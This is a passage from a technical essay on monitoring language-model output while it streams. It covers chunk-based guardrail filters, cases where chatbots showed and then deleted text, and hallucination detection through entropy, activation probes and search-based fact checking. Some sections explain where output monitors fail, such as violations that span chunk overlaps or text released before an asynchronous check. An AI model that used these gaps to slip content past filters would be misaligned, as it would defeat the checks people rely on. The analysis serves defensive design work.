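These totals leave out the wait for the first chunk, which the reader does notice. At 50 tokens per second, a ten-token chunk takes 0.2 seconds to generate, and the check brings the wait to about 0.24 seconds. The simulation also assumes that every check starts immediately, which may not hold on a busy service.

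### Chunks of a fixed size

Many commercial tools split the text into chunks of a fixed size instead of looking for the end of a sentence. NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for adding checks to chat applications, uses chunks of 200 tokens by default, according to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*. Each check after the first also covers the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk, so that a sentence that crosses the boundary appears whole in one of the checks. The second check, for example, covers tokens 151 to 400.

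If the check comes before release, the reader has to wait for the first chunk to fill. At 50 tokens per second, a 200-token chunk takes 4 seconds to fill, and a 0.3-second check brings the wait to 4.3 seconds. The table gives the fill time, without the check, for several buffer sizes at the same speed.

| Text in the buffer | Tokens | Time to fill |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average SentGuard chunk | 10 | 0.2 s |
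| NeMo's low-latency example | 50 | 1 s |
| NeMo's default | 200 | 4 s |
| NeMo's safety-first example | 300 | 6 s |
| A complete long answer | 1,000 | 20 s |

The wait matters mostly at the start, because if the model keeps writing during the checks, a new 200-token chunk (roughly 150 words) arrives every four seconds, faster than most people read.

NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* recommends chunks of 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context, such as hallucination detection. Chunks of 128 tokens are faster but more likely to miss a violation that spans two chunks. Overlapping the chunks guarantees that one check covers the whole violation only if the violation is no longer than the overlap. For example, suppose 200-token chunks overlap by 50 tokens, and a forbidden instruction starts at token 140 and becomes recognisable at token 210. The first check ends at token 200 and the second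 starts at token 151, so neither covers the whole instruction.

A longer overlap doesn't fully solve this problem because, as Frost points out, a banned pattern can have a middle section longer than whatever overlap is chosen. His filter instead records how much of each pattern it has already matched, which works for exact patterns but not for paraphrases. SentGuard handles paraphrases by reading the whole answer so far at each check, which means processing the opening repeatedly.

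NeMo can also send each chunk before checking it, and does so by default. According to NVIDIA's settings page, the buffer still fills to 200 tokens before anything goes out, so sending first would save the 0.3-second check but not the four-second wait. According to NVIDIA's blog post, however, tokens go to the reader as the model writes them. Developers who choose this setting for speed should test which description fits their version. Either way, the reader may see objectionable text before the stream ends with an error.

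### Azure and Amazon Bedrock

By default, Microsoft's Azure and Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for running language models, both check text before releasing it. AWS calls this synchronous mode. The services differ more in asynchronous mode, which sends text before checking it.

| | Azure | Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|
| Stated limit on a late alarm | About 1,000 characters | None |
| After a late alarm | Ends the stream | Blocks the chunks that follow |
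| What customers may lose | Copyright protection for text flagged late | Masking of sensitive information |

The last row follows from sending text before checking it. Masking replaces a detail such as a phone number before the reader sees it, which is impossible once the number is on the screen. AWS therefore doesn't support masking in asynchronous mode. Microsoft warns that its commitment to customers over copyright claims might not cover protected text that the filter flags only after release.

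Azure's limit still lets a lot of text through. In Microsoft's "Hey Jude" example, the alarm covers nearly 1,000 characters, all of which the service has already sent. Azure tells the application how far its checks have got, so a developer could hide unchecked text, but that would bring back much of the delay that asynchronous mode removes. In either mode, Microsoft also charges for the tokens generated before a halt, so customers pay for text they have to throw away.

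Even when a provider checks text before releasing it, the filter may be judging incomplete sentences. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) describes a setting for Bedrock agents, which use language models to carry out tasks. By default, the filter runs every 50 characters, or about eight words, so many chunks will end in the middle of a sentence. Longer intervals give the filter more text to judge and require fewer checks, but the reader waits longer for each chunk.

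### Showing text and then deleting it

An application that shows text before checking it can delete the text if a check later flags it. Microsoft's Bing chatbot did this during a conversation with the journalist Kevin Roose in February 2023. BigDATAwire (2023) reports that when Roose asked about its "shadow self", the chatbot wrote about hacking banks and nuclear plants. The words quickly disappeared, apparently because of a safety filter, and the same thing happened later in the conversation. But Roose had already read the words, and press coverage took them to a much larger audience.

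The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek has deleted its answers on politically sensitive subjects. When Fortune (2025) asked about Tiananmen Square, DeepSeek began to describe the 1989 massacre, then replaced its answer with a message that the subject was "beyond my current scope". It also wrote and then deleted several paragraphs about human rights violations against the Uyghurs. When the German broadcaster DW asked about Taiwan's status, the answer vanished seconds after it was complete. DW copied the answer before it vanished and quoted it in its report.

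Readers don't need to be quick to keep text that is later removed, because they can record their screens. Futurism's *I'm Sorry Dave* describes a recording in which DeepSeek writes about the "Tank Man" photograph from Tiananmen Square before the text disappears. DeepSeek was suppressing political facts, but a recording would also preserve instructions for building a bomb.

Deleting text can also draw attention to it. Gazzetta's *A Chinese AI censors by coordinates, not keywords* describes a test in which researchers asked DeepSeek hundreds of questions about labour rights. They first noticed that answers appeared and then vanished mid-sentence. A buffer would have hidden both the text and the moment the filter reacted.

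### Readers who won't wait

The usual objection to checking the full response first is that people won't wait for long answers. At 50 tokens per second, the reader of a 1,000-token answer would wait 20 seconds to see any text. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites a common guideline that people's attention breaks after about 10 seconds, and earlier studies that found more strain and frustration with delays of 8 to 9 seconds. At the same speed, a model can generate 500 tokens, or about 375 words, in 10 seconds, which is enough for most short replies but not for many reports and programs.

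Waiting for the full text causes a much shorter delay when replies are short. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) measured waiting times in a chat tool for researchers. The first text appeared after a median of 0.55 to 2.04 seconds with streaming and 1.29 to 3.09 seconds without it, depending on the model and set-up. The replies were probably about 600 to 800 characters long, judging by how long the tool took to display them. A service that gives answers of this length could wait for the full text and delay the reader by only about a second.

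Slower answers do seem to discourage people. *Worth the Wait* (Chen, 2026) studied a site where visitors compare chatbot answers and vote on them without knowing which model wrote them. Across 324,029 conversations, visitors were less likely to ask a follow-up question when the first exchange was slow. They were also not detectably more likely to vote for slower answers, so they did not seem to see a long wait as a sign of quality.

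Chen also found that the way text arrives affects how people judge it. The same stored answer won 57% of its decisive votes when the site streamed it and 29% when the site replayed it from storage. Voters more often called the replayed version incomplete, superficial or incorrect. This is a problem for full-response checks if readers react this way to any answer that appears all at once. But readers might react differently to an answer that appears after a long check than to one that appears immediately.

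Some developers have already turned buffering off because of the delay. *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, an AI SDK help page for developers, covers complaints that Azure's text arrives slowly and "in big chunks", and includes a fix from users, who switched to the asynchronous filter. One developer who made this change reported in *GPT4o Hangs after first chunk*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that the model "started responding in lightning speed". These are only anecdotes, but any developer whose customers complain about a four-second wait could be tempted to do the same. Developers have much less reason to turn off a buffer of about ten tokens.

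## The case for detecting false statements from the model's own internal signals

A sentence buffer does little to catch a false date, such as 1923 for the opening of the Sydney Harbour Bridge, because the complete sentence still reads like a true one. But the model may have come close to writing a different year. The case for internal monitoring is that a monitor can detect this uncertainty in the model's probabilities and activations as the model writes.

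Kelp reads activations to detect harm, which takes very little computation. A probe, a small classifier trained on activations, can check for errors in the same way. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. On Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, that takes about 8,000 multiplications per token, compared with roughly 70 billion for the model itself.

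The argument applies only to errors the model is uncertain about. A model that has learned the wrong year may write it with full confidence.

### Uncertainty about the next token

The most direct measure is token entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. At position i,

Hᵢ = −Σ p(v) · log p(v)

where the sum covers every token v in the vocabulary and p(v) is the probability of v given the text so far. Suppose the model has written "The bridge opened in 19". If it gives "32" a probability of 0.97 and "23" a probability of 0.03, the entropy is 0.13. If it gives "32" a probability of 0.40, "23" 0.35 and "30" 0.25, the entropy is 1.08. A related measure, perplexity, is 1 divided by the probability of the token the model picked. It is 1.03 if the model picks "32" in the first case and 2.86 if it picks "23" in the second.

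Both measures mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. After "The bridge", a model might continue with "opened", "was" or "first", and any of these could lead to a true sentence. The entropy is high even though the text contains no error.

*Detecting Token-Level Hallucinations Using Variance Signals* (Kumar, 2025) treats instability between a model's answers as hallucination. The method generates three answers to each prompt and flags a position if the log-probability of the token there varies a lot between them. It flagged 72% of tokens from GPT-Neo, a model with 125 million parameters, and 27% from the much larger Mistral 7B. Kumar reports these shares as hallucination rates but never checks which flagged tokens were false, so they don't measure how accurately the method detects false statements. The method also compares tokens by position, so it can flag answers that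 differ only in wording.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures uncertainty about meaning instead of wording. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes calculating it by sampling several answers to the same question, grouping the answers that mean the same thing, and computing the entropy of the groups. Two answers belong in the same group if a separate language model classifies each as entailing the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as one answer to a question about the capital of France.

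Suppose a model answers a question about the bridge's opening year ten times. Six answers give 1932 in various wordings, three give 1923 and one gives 1930. The share of answers in each group serves as its probability p, and each group adds −p · log p to the total:

| Meaning | Answers | p | −p · log p |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1932 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| 1923 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 1930 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
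| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

Ten different years would give an entropy of 2.30, and ten matching answers would give 0, even if they all gave 1923. The entailment rule can also separate answers that don't conflict. "March 1932" entails "1932", but "1932" doesn't entail "March 1932", so the two can end up in different groups and raise the entropy.

The main drawback is that sampling five to ten answers takes five to ten times as much computation as writing one. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) presents a statistical method that needs 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance. That would cut ten samples to about six, which is still a lot of extra text to generate for every answer the reader sees.

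### Predicting semantic entropy from one answer

Kossen and colleagues tried to get the same information from a single answer. They had a model write one answer to each question and stored its activations at a chosen token. For each question, they also sampled ten more answers, calculated the semantic entropy and labelled it high or low, using the cutoff that best split the scores into two groups. They then trained a linear probe to predict the label from the stored activations. The trained probe needs no extra samples.

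The researchers read the activations either near the end of the answer or at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. Reading them at the earlier position could let a service decide not to answer. Training the probe doesn't require reference answers, because the probe learns to predict how much the model's answers disagree with each other, not whether they are true.

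On new kinds of questions, these probes predicted errors better than probes trained directly on whether answers were correct. They didn't match full semantic entropy, which takes ten times as much computation.

The answers in these tests were no longer than about a sentence. A long answer can contain dozens of claims, and a single score for the whole answer doesn't show which of them to doubt.

### Labelling names, dates and citations

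Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to detect false entities, such as names, places, dates, quantities and citations, in long answers. An entity occupies a few neighbouring tokens, so a monitor can check it as soon as it appears, whereas to check a claim it usually has to wait for the end of the sentence.

To collect examples, the researchers combined LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 factual prompts, with about ten times as many new ones. The new prompts covered specialist topics, biographies, research citations and landmark American court cases. Each prompt asked for as many names, numbers, dates and other details as possible, which encouraged the models to make things up. The resulting text is useful for training but probably contains more false entities than ordinary chat.

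Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with access to web search, then extracted the entities from each answer and labelled them "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". An entity had to be right in context, so a real person credited with someone else's discovery would count as an error. The researchers treated both "not supported" and "insufficient information" as hallucinated, so an obscure but true detail could be wrongly counted as a hallucination. Claude sometimes labelled passages it had invented, so the researchers discarded any label whose text did not appear in the original answer.

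To audit Claude's labels, the researchers had a human annotator check 50 entities by web search, and the annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of them. They also planted 904 errors in 100 texts adapted from Wikipedia. Claude caught 729 of the errors, or 80.6%, but wrongly marked 15.8% of the unchanged entities as hallucinated. Real hallucinations may be harder to check than errors in Wikipedia text, so Claude's true error rates could be higher.

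These error rates matter a lot if most entities are true. Suppose 200 of 1,000 entities are false. At the audited rates, Claude would correctly label 161 of them as hallucinated but also give that label to 126 true entities, so 44% of the "hallucinated" labels would be wrong. A probe trained on such labels may learn some of Claude's mistakes. Because the test labels come from the same process, repeating those mistakes can also raise the probe's test score.

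### Training the probe

The probe gives token i a score

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

where hᵢ is the list of activations for that token at one layer of the model, w is a list of learned weights and b is a learned constant. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A sum of −2 becomes 0.12, for example, and a sum of 1.1 becomes 0.75. Obeso and colleagues used a layer about 95% of the way through the model.

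They couldn't simply train every token to match the label of its entity, because often only part of an entity is wrong. In "born in 2002", the error may lie entirely in the final "02". They therefore combined two losses:

L = (1 − ω) · Σᵢ wᵢ · BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω · Σₛ BCE(yₛ, max pᵢ)

BCE is binary cross-entropy, which the Streaming Content Monitor also uses. The first sum covers each token i, with label yᵢ. The weight wᵢ is 10 for tokens inside entities and 1 elsewhere, so that the many ordinary words don't dominate. The second sum, the span-maximum loss, covers each entity s and compares its label yₛ with the highest score among its tokens.

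Suppose a false entity has four tokens with scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The first loss penalises the three low scores by 2.3, 2.3 and 1.6. The span-maximum loss is only 0.11, because one high score is enough to catch the error. If the same entity is true, the span-maximum loss is 2.3, so every token in a true entity has to score low to keep the loss low.

During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe learns from every token at first and later concentrates on the most revealing one. Learning from every token first makes training more stable. Anthropic gradually introduced the maximum score into its output classifier for a similar reason.

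A linear probe leaves the language model unchanged. The researchers also trained a stronger version with LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights inserted into the model's layers. The adapters adjust the activations to make errors easier to detect, but they also change what the model writes.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the LoRA settings behind the main results raised AUC from 0.85 to 0.89. But GPT-4.1 rated the altered model's answers above the original's only 34% of the time, and the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 70.9% to 67.4%. The researchers fixed both problems by penalising changes in the model's next-token probabilities. AUC stayed at 0.89, while that share rose to 53% and the MMLU score to 71.2%, so the penalised version is the one to consider for actual use.

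### How well the probes work

The table compares the AUC of the probes with that of entropy measures on Llama 3.3 70B. LongFact and HealthBench (a set of medical prompts) elicit long answers, while TriviaQA consists of short factual questions.

| Test | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LongFact | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
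| TriviaQA | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The HealthBench result best shows how well the probes generalise, because the researchers used none of its prompts for training. MATH, a set of mathematics problems, was also new to the probes. Its solutions contain no labelled entities, so the researchers scored each solution by its highest-scoring token and tested whether that score predicted a wrong final answer. The probes seem to have learned to recognise more than made-up names.

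The comparison on long answers is somewhat unfair to semantic entropy, which was designed for whole answers to short questions. Obeso and colleagues adapted it by cutting the text just before each entity and sampling ten continuations of up to twice the entity's length. Many passages can continue in several true ways, which raises the entropy even when the model has made no error. The probes also learned from thousands of labelled examples, while semantic entropy used none.

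On short answers, the older measures do much better. With Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, token entropy reached an AUC of 0.94, slightly above the linear probe's 0.92. But those scores may all be too high, because questions that the model got right on some of five attempts and wrong on others were excluded.

Training on long answers also matters. Probes trained only on short answers stayed about 0.10 AUC behind probes trained on long answers when tested on long ones, no matter how many examples they had. The gap was less than 0.05 when probes trained on long answers were tested on short ones.

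Asking the model whether one of its sentences contained a hallucination worked fairly well on short answers, with AUCs of 0.81 to 0.89. On long answers, the AUCs were 0.58 to 0.68, not far above chance.

A probe with an AUC of 0.90 still misses many errors. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of true entities, the LoRA probe caught 72% of the false ones on LongFact with the 70B model and 68% with the 8B model. Semantic entropy caught 39% and 27%, respectively. Obeso and colleagues conclude that their probes aren't reliable enough for high-stakes use. A long answer with dozens of true entities also creates many chances for a false alarm.

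### What the probes may be detecting

If a probe detected only the uncertainty of the model that wrote the text, it should work poorly on text from another model. Obeso and colleagues tested this by training a LoRA probe on each of five models and having it read the other models' answers. The AUC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on answers from the probe's own model.

One explanation is that different models are uncertain about the same obscure facts. Another is that the probe partly measures how plausible a statement seems to a well-trained model reading it, regardless of which model wrote it. Larger models made better detectors, which fits the second explanation because they have learned more facts. All the probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because that text included true details that the smaller detectors hadn't learned.

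*Grounding Probes* (2026) also uses one model's activations to check text from others, but it tests for a narrower kind of error. In its dataset, RAGTruth, models answer from supplied documents, and a hallucination is a statement the documents don't support. The probe reached an F1 of 0.763, against 0.792 for a competing detector. On two models that hallucinated in only about 10% of cases, its F1 dropped to about 0.40. The paper also warns that a probe trained and tested on labels from the same annotation rules may be learning the rules instead of the truth. The same could be true of the entity probes. When Obeso and colleagues had a second Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4, relabel 224 answers, the AUC rose by about 0.01, but two related models may share the same labeling habits.

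If probes work across models, a company that rents a closed model could use an open one to monitor its answers. But the company would have to run the open model as well, so it would lose the main saving that comes from reading the generating model's own activations.

Studies also disagree on whether activations reveal more than the model's output does. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that measures of output confidence had a higher AUC than linear probes in every tested model above 410 million parameters, by up to 0.157. However, the probes could give a warning before the model wrote its first token. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) found that probes outperformed detectors that sample several answers. The probes' AUC was 0.90 to 0.93 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and at least 0.997 on HaluEval-QA. The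 nearly perfect HaluEval-QA score may mean that the dataset's false answers have a recognisable style, so the TruthfulQA result is more informative.

A third test, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), gave output-based methods more information. The baseline took four finished answers to each question and used each answer's length, its token probabilities, and how many of the other three agreed with it. Adding a probe that read the model's activations before the answer brought no measurable improvement. But the baseline needs four finished answers, so it can't stop the first one midway.

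The evidence for probes is therefore strongest for long answers, where sampling takes a lot of compute and token entropy works poorly. On short questions, a developer should first check whether token entropy works well enough, since it needs no training.

### Halting uncertain answers

A service can use a probe for selective answering, declining to answer when the estimated risk of error is too high. Obeso and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They scored each token as the model wrote it, and if any score was above a threshold, they stopped the answer and replaced it with a statement such as "I don't know".

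At a threshold of 0.5, the share of questions that Llama 3.3 70B attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%, and the accuracy of its attempted answers rose from 27.9% to 50.4%. The table shows the results for all five models as answers per 1,000 questions.

| Model | Correct, no halting | Correct, with halting | Wrong, no halting | Wrong, with halting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 212 | 96 | 549 | 95 |
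| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 11 | 81 | 11 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 55 | 29 | 240 | 47 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 54 | 21 | 544 | 71 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44 | 13 | 750 | 99 |

Halting removed 80% to 87% of the wrong answers, but also 46% to 71% of the correct ones. Obeso and colleagues say that reducing hallucinations meaningfully means losing about half of the correct answers, which they call impractical for users who expect an assistant to be both accurate and helpful.

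Whether halting is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a correct one does. Suppose the two are equal for Llama 3.3 70B. Without halting, the model gives 549 wrong answers and 212 correct ones, so it does far more harm than good. With halting, the counts are 95 and 96, so the service would be about as useful if it declined every question. At this threshold, halting is the best option only when a wrong answer does between about a quarter as much harm as a correct one does good and about the same amount. Below that range, the service should answer without halting, and above it, the service should decline every question.

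SimpleQA is very hard for these models, and halting should interrupt fewer responses on tasks where most answers are correct. In the *Proto-Introspection* tests, a different probe read the model's reasoning up to the line with its final answer. The researcher kept the 70% of answers ranked highest by this probe and some surface features of the text, and 92.6% were correct, compared with 88.4% when ranking by the surface features alone. When 95% of answers were kept, the difference was within the noise.

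### Correcting the flagged claim

A false date doesn't make the rest of an answer useless, so a system could correct the date and let the answer continue. It could try to do this by pushing the model's activations away from the pattern that the probe associates with errors. *Detection Without Correction* found no evidence that this gives reliable control over hallucinations. A probe can detect a pattern that accompanies errors even if the pattern doesn't cause them.

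In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) had the model reconsider its own claim instead. Working at Goodfire, a company that studies language models' internals, they used Google's Gemma 3 12B and the LongFact++ prompts that Obeso and colleagues wrote. One probe located each entity and another estimated whether it was false. When the second probe flagged an entity, the model decided in a separate context whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim.

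The researchers then trained the model to do this better. At first, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the quality of the retractions and corrections. The researchers trained two more probes to imitate those ratings, then used the probes to supply rewards for further training at about one-ninetieth of Gemini's cost per correction.

The full system made the model 58% less likely to hallucinate. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from the model making fewer errors in the first place, 13 from fixing the flagged claims, and 35 from inserting the corrections into the answer, which made errors in the rest of the text less likely. Without the inserted corrections, the reduction was 31%.

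This avoids throwing away a whole answer because of one doubtful name, but takes more computation. For the 58% result, the model wrote 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim, and a probe chose the best. A streaming service would also have to pause the text or let the reader see the claim before its correction.

### Finding errors in reasoning

An entity probe isn't designed to catch a mistake in an argument whose names and dates are all correct. In May 2026, Min, Pang and colleagues published *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, which describes TokenHD, a detector they built for mathematics and later extended to computer code. They argue that search tools can largely deal with factual errors, while mistakes in reasoning remain hard to find.

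TokenHD is a separate Qwen3 model, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, that scores each token of a finished solution without reading the activations of the model that wrote it. To train it, the researchers had four language models mark the errors in solutions by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. They combined the marks into one score per token, giving more weight to the models that agreed best with a set of high-quality labels. The test labels came from two other OpenAI models, GPT-5 and o3.

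The 8B detector located the wrong tokens in incorrect solutions to a set of 500 mathematics problems with an F1 of 65, and the 0.6B version scored 64. QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model, scored 55, and OpenAI's o4-mini scored 71. The 8B detector did worse on solutions by Gemini 2.0 Flash, with an F1 of 41. On one set of programming problems it scored 49, then 74 after the researchers added code to its training data.

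On correct solutions, the 8B detector left 98.7% of the tokens unflagged, which means about four false flags in an average 300-token solution. A service that halted at the first flag could lose many correct solutions if the flags are spread out, but fewer if they are concentrated in a few solutions. Min and colleagues designed the detector for use after an answer is complete and didn't test it for stopping answers midway.

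Its AUC of 0.87 to 0.90 looks almost the same as that of the entity probes, but the two figures measure different things:

| | Entity probes | TokenHD |
|---|---|---|
| Unit that receives a score | A name, date or other entity | A single token |
| Text in the test | Long factual answers | Incorrect mathematics solutions only |
| Source of the labels | Claude 4 Sonnet with web search | GPT-5 and o3 |
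| AUC | 0.90 | 0.87–0.90 |

Min and colleagues calculated AUC only within incorrect solutions, so it measures how well the detector locates an error in a solution known to contain one. The entity probes' MATH score of 0.88 instead measures how well the probes separate correct solutions from incorrect ones. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that probes generally score lower when they locate each wrong token than when they judge a whole response.

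Long reasoning creates a further problem for probes that combine the activations from everything the model has written so far. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) explains that each new step changes the combined result less as the reasoning gets longer, so an error late in a long argument may barely affect it.

Most of these detectors have been tested only on older or smaller models. Gemma 3 12B is the newest model for which a literature search found a published test of entity probes. Only the developers of closed models can read those models' activations. Results from Llama 3.3 70B may not carry over to the strongest models of 2026. If newer models make fewer errors, a larger share of a probe's alarms will be false.

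## The case for checking statements against outside evidence

The argument for outside evidence is that whether a statement is true depends on the world, so a checker needs information about the world that the model may lack. For example, if a model has learned the wrong opening year for the Sydney Harbour Bridge as fact, a check of its internal signals can miss the error.

Language models tend to judge facts badly without outside evidence. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT judge the individual facts in short biographies it had written. It rated about 90% of the facts true without any documents, but 65% when given passages from Wikipedia. Human checkers found support for 58%.

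### Splitting an answer into facts

Long answers are hard to mark as simply true or false. Even single sentences are often too long a unit, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Min, Krishna and colleagues therefore split each answer into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. ChatGPT's sentences had 4.4 of them on average. The FActScore of an answer y is the share of its atomic facts that a chosen source supports:

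f(y) = (1 / |A|) · Σ 1[C supports a]

Here A is the list of atomic facts in the answer, a is one of those facts and C is the source. The term in the sum is 1 if C supports the fact and 0 if not. "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1923 and carries cars and trains" contains three facts, two of them right, so it scores 0.67. A model's score is its average over the questions it answers.

The researchers first did this by hand. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people, and freelancers checked each claim against English Wikipedia at a cost of about $4 per biography. Wikipedia supported 42.5% of the claims from OpenAI's InstructGPT, 58.3% from ChatGPT and 71.5% from Perplexity, which had a search engine. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. All three systems also made more errors later in the text, perhaps partly because early mistakes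 led to others. These models are long out of date, but researchers still use the method.

To automate the scoring, Min, Krishna and colleagues had a program retrieve Wikipedia passages for each fact and a language model judge whether the fact was true. The best version for each system came within two percentage points of its human score. But a score can be accurate even when many verdicts are wrong, because opposite errors cancel out. If a checker wrongly accepts ten of 100 facts and wrongly rejects another ten, the score is exactly right even though 20 verdicts are wrong. The researchers say that their checker is imperfect on individual facts, which is a problem for a monitor that uses those verdicts to halt or correct an answer.

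### Counting the searches

FActScore compares each fact with a single Wikipedia page, so it rejects some facts that other pages support, as *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) points out. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, searches Google instead. It splits the answer into facts, rewrites each one to make sense on its own and checks that it is relevant. It then writes a search query for the fact and judges the fact against the results.

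This adds up quickly. Take a paragraph of four sentences with 4.4 facts each, or about 18 facts. If each step takes one request and SAFE searches once per fact, the count is:

| Step | Model calls | Searches |
|---|---:|---:|
| Split each sentence into facts | 4 | – |
| Make each fact self-contained | 18 | – |
| Check relevance | 18 | – |
| Write a query | 18 | – |
| Search | – | 18 |
| Judge the fact | 18 | – |
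| Total | 76 | 18 |

A model that writes 50 tokens per second would finish this paragraph in about two seconds. If each of the 94 requests took half a second and ran one after another, the check would take 47 seconds. A developer could check all the facts in parallel, but each fact still needs six steps in order, which take three seconds and can't begin until the sentence is complete. Parallel checking also doesn't reduce the total computation. Obeso and colleagues trained their entity probes partly because they considered such pipelines too slow and expensive for monitoring during generation.

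### Faster checkers

Measured times are no better than this estimate. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports timings for VeriScore, a similar pipeline from 2024 that skips opinions, advice and other unverifiable statements. An average answer had 14 sentences and 23 verifiable claims, so checking it took 14 model calls to extract the claims, 23 searches, and 23 more model calls to judge them.

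VeriFastScore reduces the work to one search per sentence and a single model call. It combines the search results, about 4,000 tokens of text, and gives them to a version of Llama 3.1 8B that its developers trained to list the claims and judge them all at once.

| | Searching | Model calls | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| VeriScore | 21.4 s | 83.0 s | 104.4 s |
| VeriFastScore | 13.5 s | 9.5 s | 23.0 s |

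Rajendhran and colleagues report a speed-up of 6.6 times, though the average times in their table imply only 4.5. With either speed-up, checking an answer still takes longer than generating it. The answers in their datasets average 300 to 370 tokens, which take six or seven seconds to generate at 50 tokens per second. The researchers name latency as a remaining bottleneck.

The faster system is also less thorough. It gave the same verdict as VeriScore on 66% of claims, gave a different verdict on 18%, and missed 15%. VeriScore makes mistakes too, so these figures measure agreement rather than accuracy. The two methods agreed closely when ranking whole models by how factual they are, with a correlation of 0.94. That is good enough for a benchmark, but a monitor that misses 15% of claims is much less useful for catching a particular invented court case.

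Another way to save time is to search less. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes FaStFact, which extracts claims from larger chunks of text and skips the search when the checking model is confident of its verdict. Skipping the search loses some of the benefit of outside evidence, because a checking model that learned the same wrong date as the model that wrote the answer may confidently approve the error.

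### Searching when confidence drops

FActScore, SAFE and their successors check text after it has been written, but researchers have also tried to bring in evidence while the model is writing. *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu et al., 2023) presented FLARE, which has the model draft its next sentence and then checks the probability of each token. If every token has a probability of at least a threshold θ, FLARE keeps the draft. Otherwise, it searches for documents and has the model write the sentence again with those documents in its prompt. Raising θ from 0 to 1 takes FLARE from never searching to searching for every sentence.

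An error in a draft can make a bad search query. In one of the researchers' examples, the model writes that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, when he attended the University of Delaware. A search for that sentence might return pages about the wrong university. FLARE therefore deletes the doubtful words from the query, or has another model turn them into a question, such as "Which university did Joe Biden attend?"

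Jiang and colleagues tested FLARE with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. On questions that require combining facts from two Wikipedia articles, the model got 28.2% exactly right with no search, 39.4% with one search at the start and 51.0% with FLARE. On yes-or-no questions that require common sense, a single search lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 68.6%, while FLARE raised it to 77.3%. Irrelevant documents can apparently distract a model from an answer it would otherwise have got right.

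FLARE's gains were small on other tests. It beat a single search by 1.3 points on long answers to ambiguous questions and by 1.0 on summarisation. Each test used at most 500 examples, so differences this small could be due to chance. The researchers found no significant gain on two more datasets, one of short conversational replies and one of open-ended explanations.

FLARE also misses false sentences that the model writes confidently, because it relies on internal signals that don't flag them and so never triggers a search. Its repeated stops add computation, since a simple implementation has to reprocess the text after every search. *Evolve* (2026), which uses small models, instead collects the material before writing begins and then generates the answer in one pass. This avoids the interruptions, but nothing then checks whether the answer matches the material.

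### Repairing each sentence before the next

*EVER* (Kang, Ni and Yao, 2023) removed the confidence test and checked every sentence to prevent "snowballing", in which a model makes one false statement and then writes others to fit it. Editing the finished text deals with this poorly because one mistake may have become several by then.

EVER picks out the details in each new sentence that could be wrong, such as dates, jobs and places, and turns each one into a yes-or-no question. For example, a sentence about the gymnast Shin Jea-hwan leads to the question "Is Shin Jea-hwan an artistic gymnast?" A model uses search results to answer "true", "false" or "not enough information". If the evidence contradicts a detail, EVER corrects it. If there isn't enough evidence, EVER rewrites the whole sentence and checks it again. If EVER still can't verify the sentence, it labels it "not sure" in a long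 answer, or declines to answer if the question is a short one.

The experiment compared several ways of using evidence on the 183 biographies. The table shows the FActScore of each.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---:|---:|
| No documents, no check | 36.8 | 71.8 |
| No documents, model checks each sentence itself | 46.7 | 75.2 |
| No documents, each sentence checked by search | 76.9 | 94.5 |
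| Documents supplied first, no check | 79.4 | 92.7 |
| Documents supplied first, each sentence checked by search | 86.4 | 95.8 |

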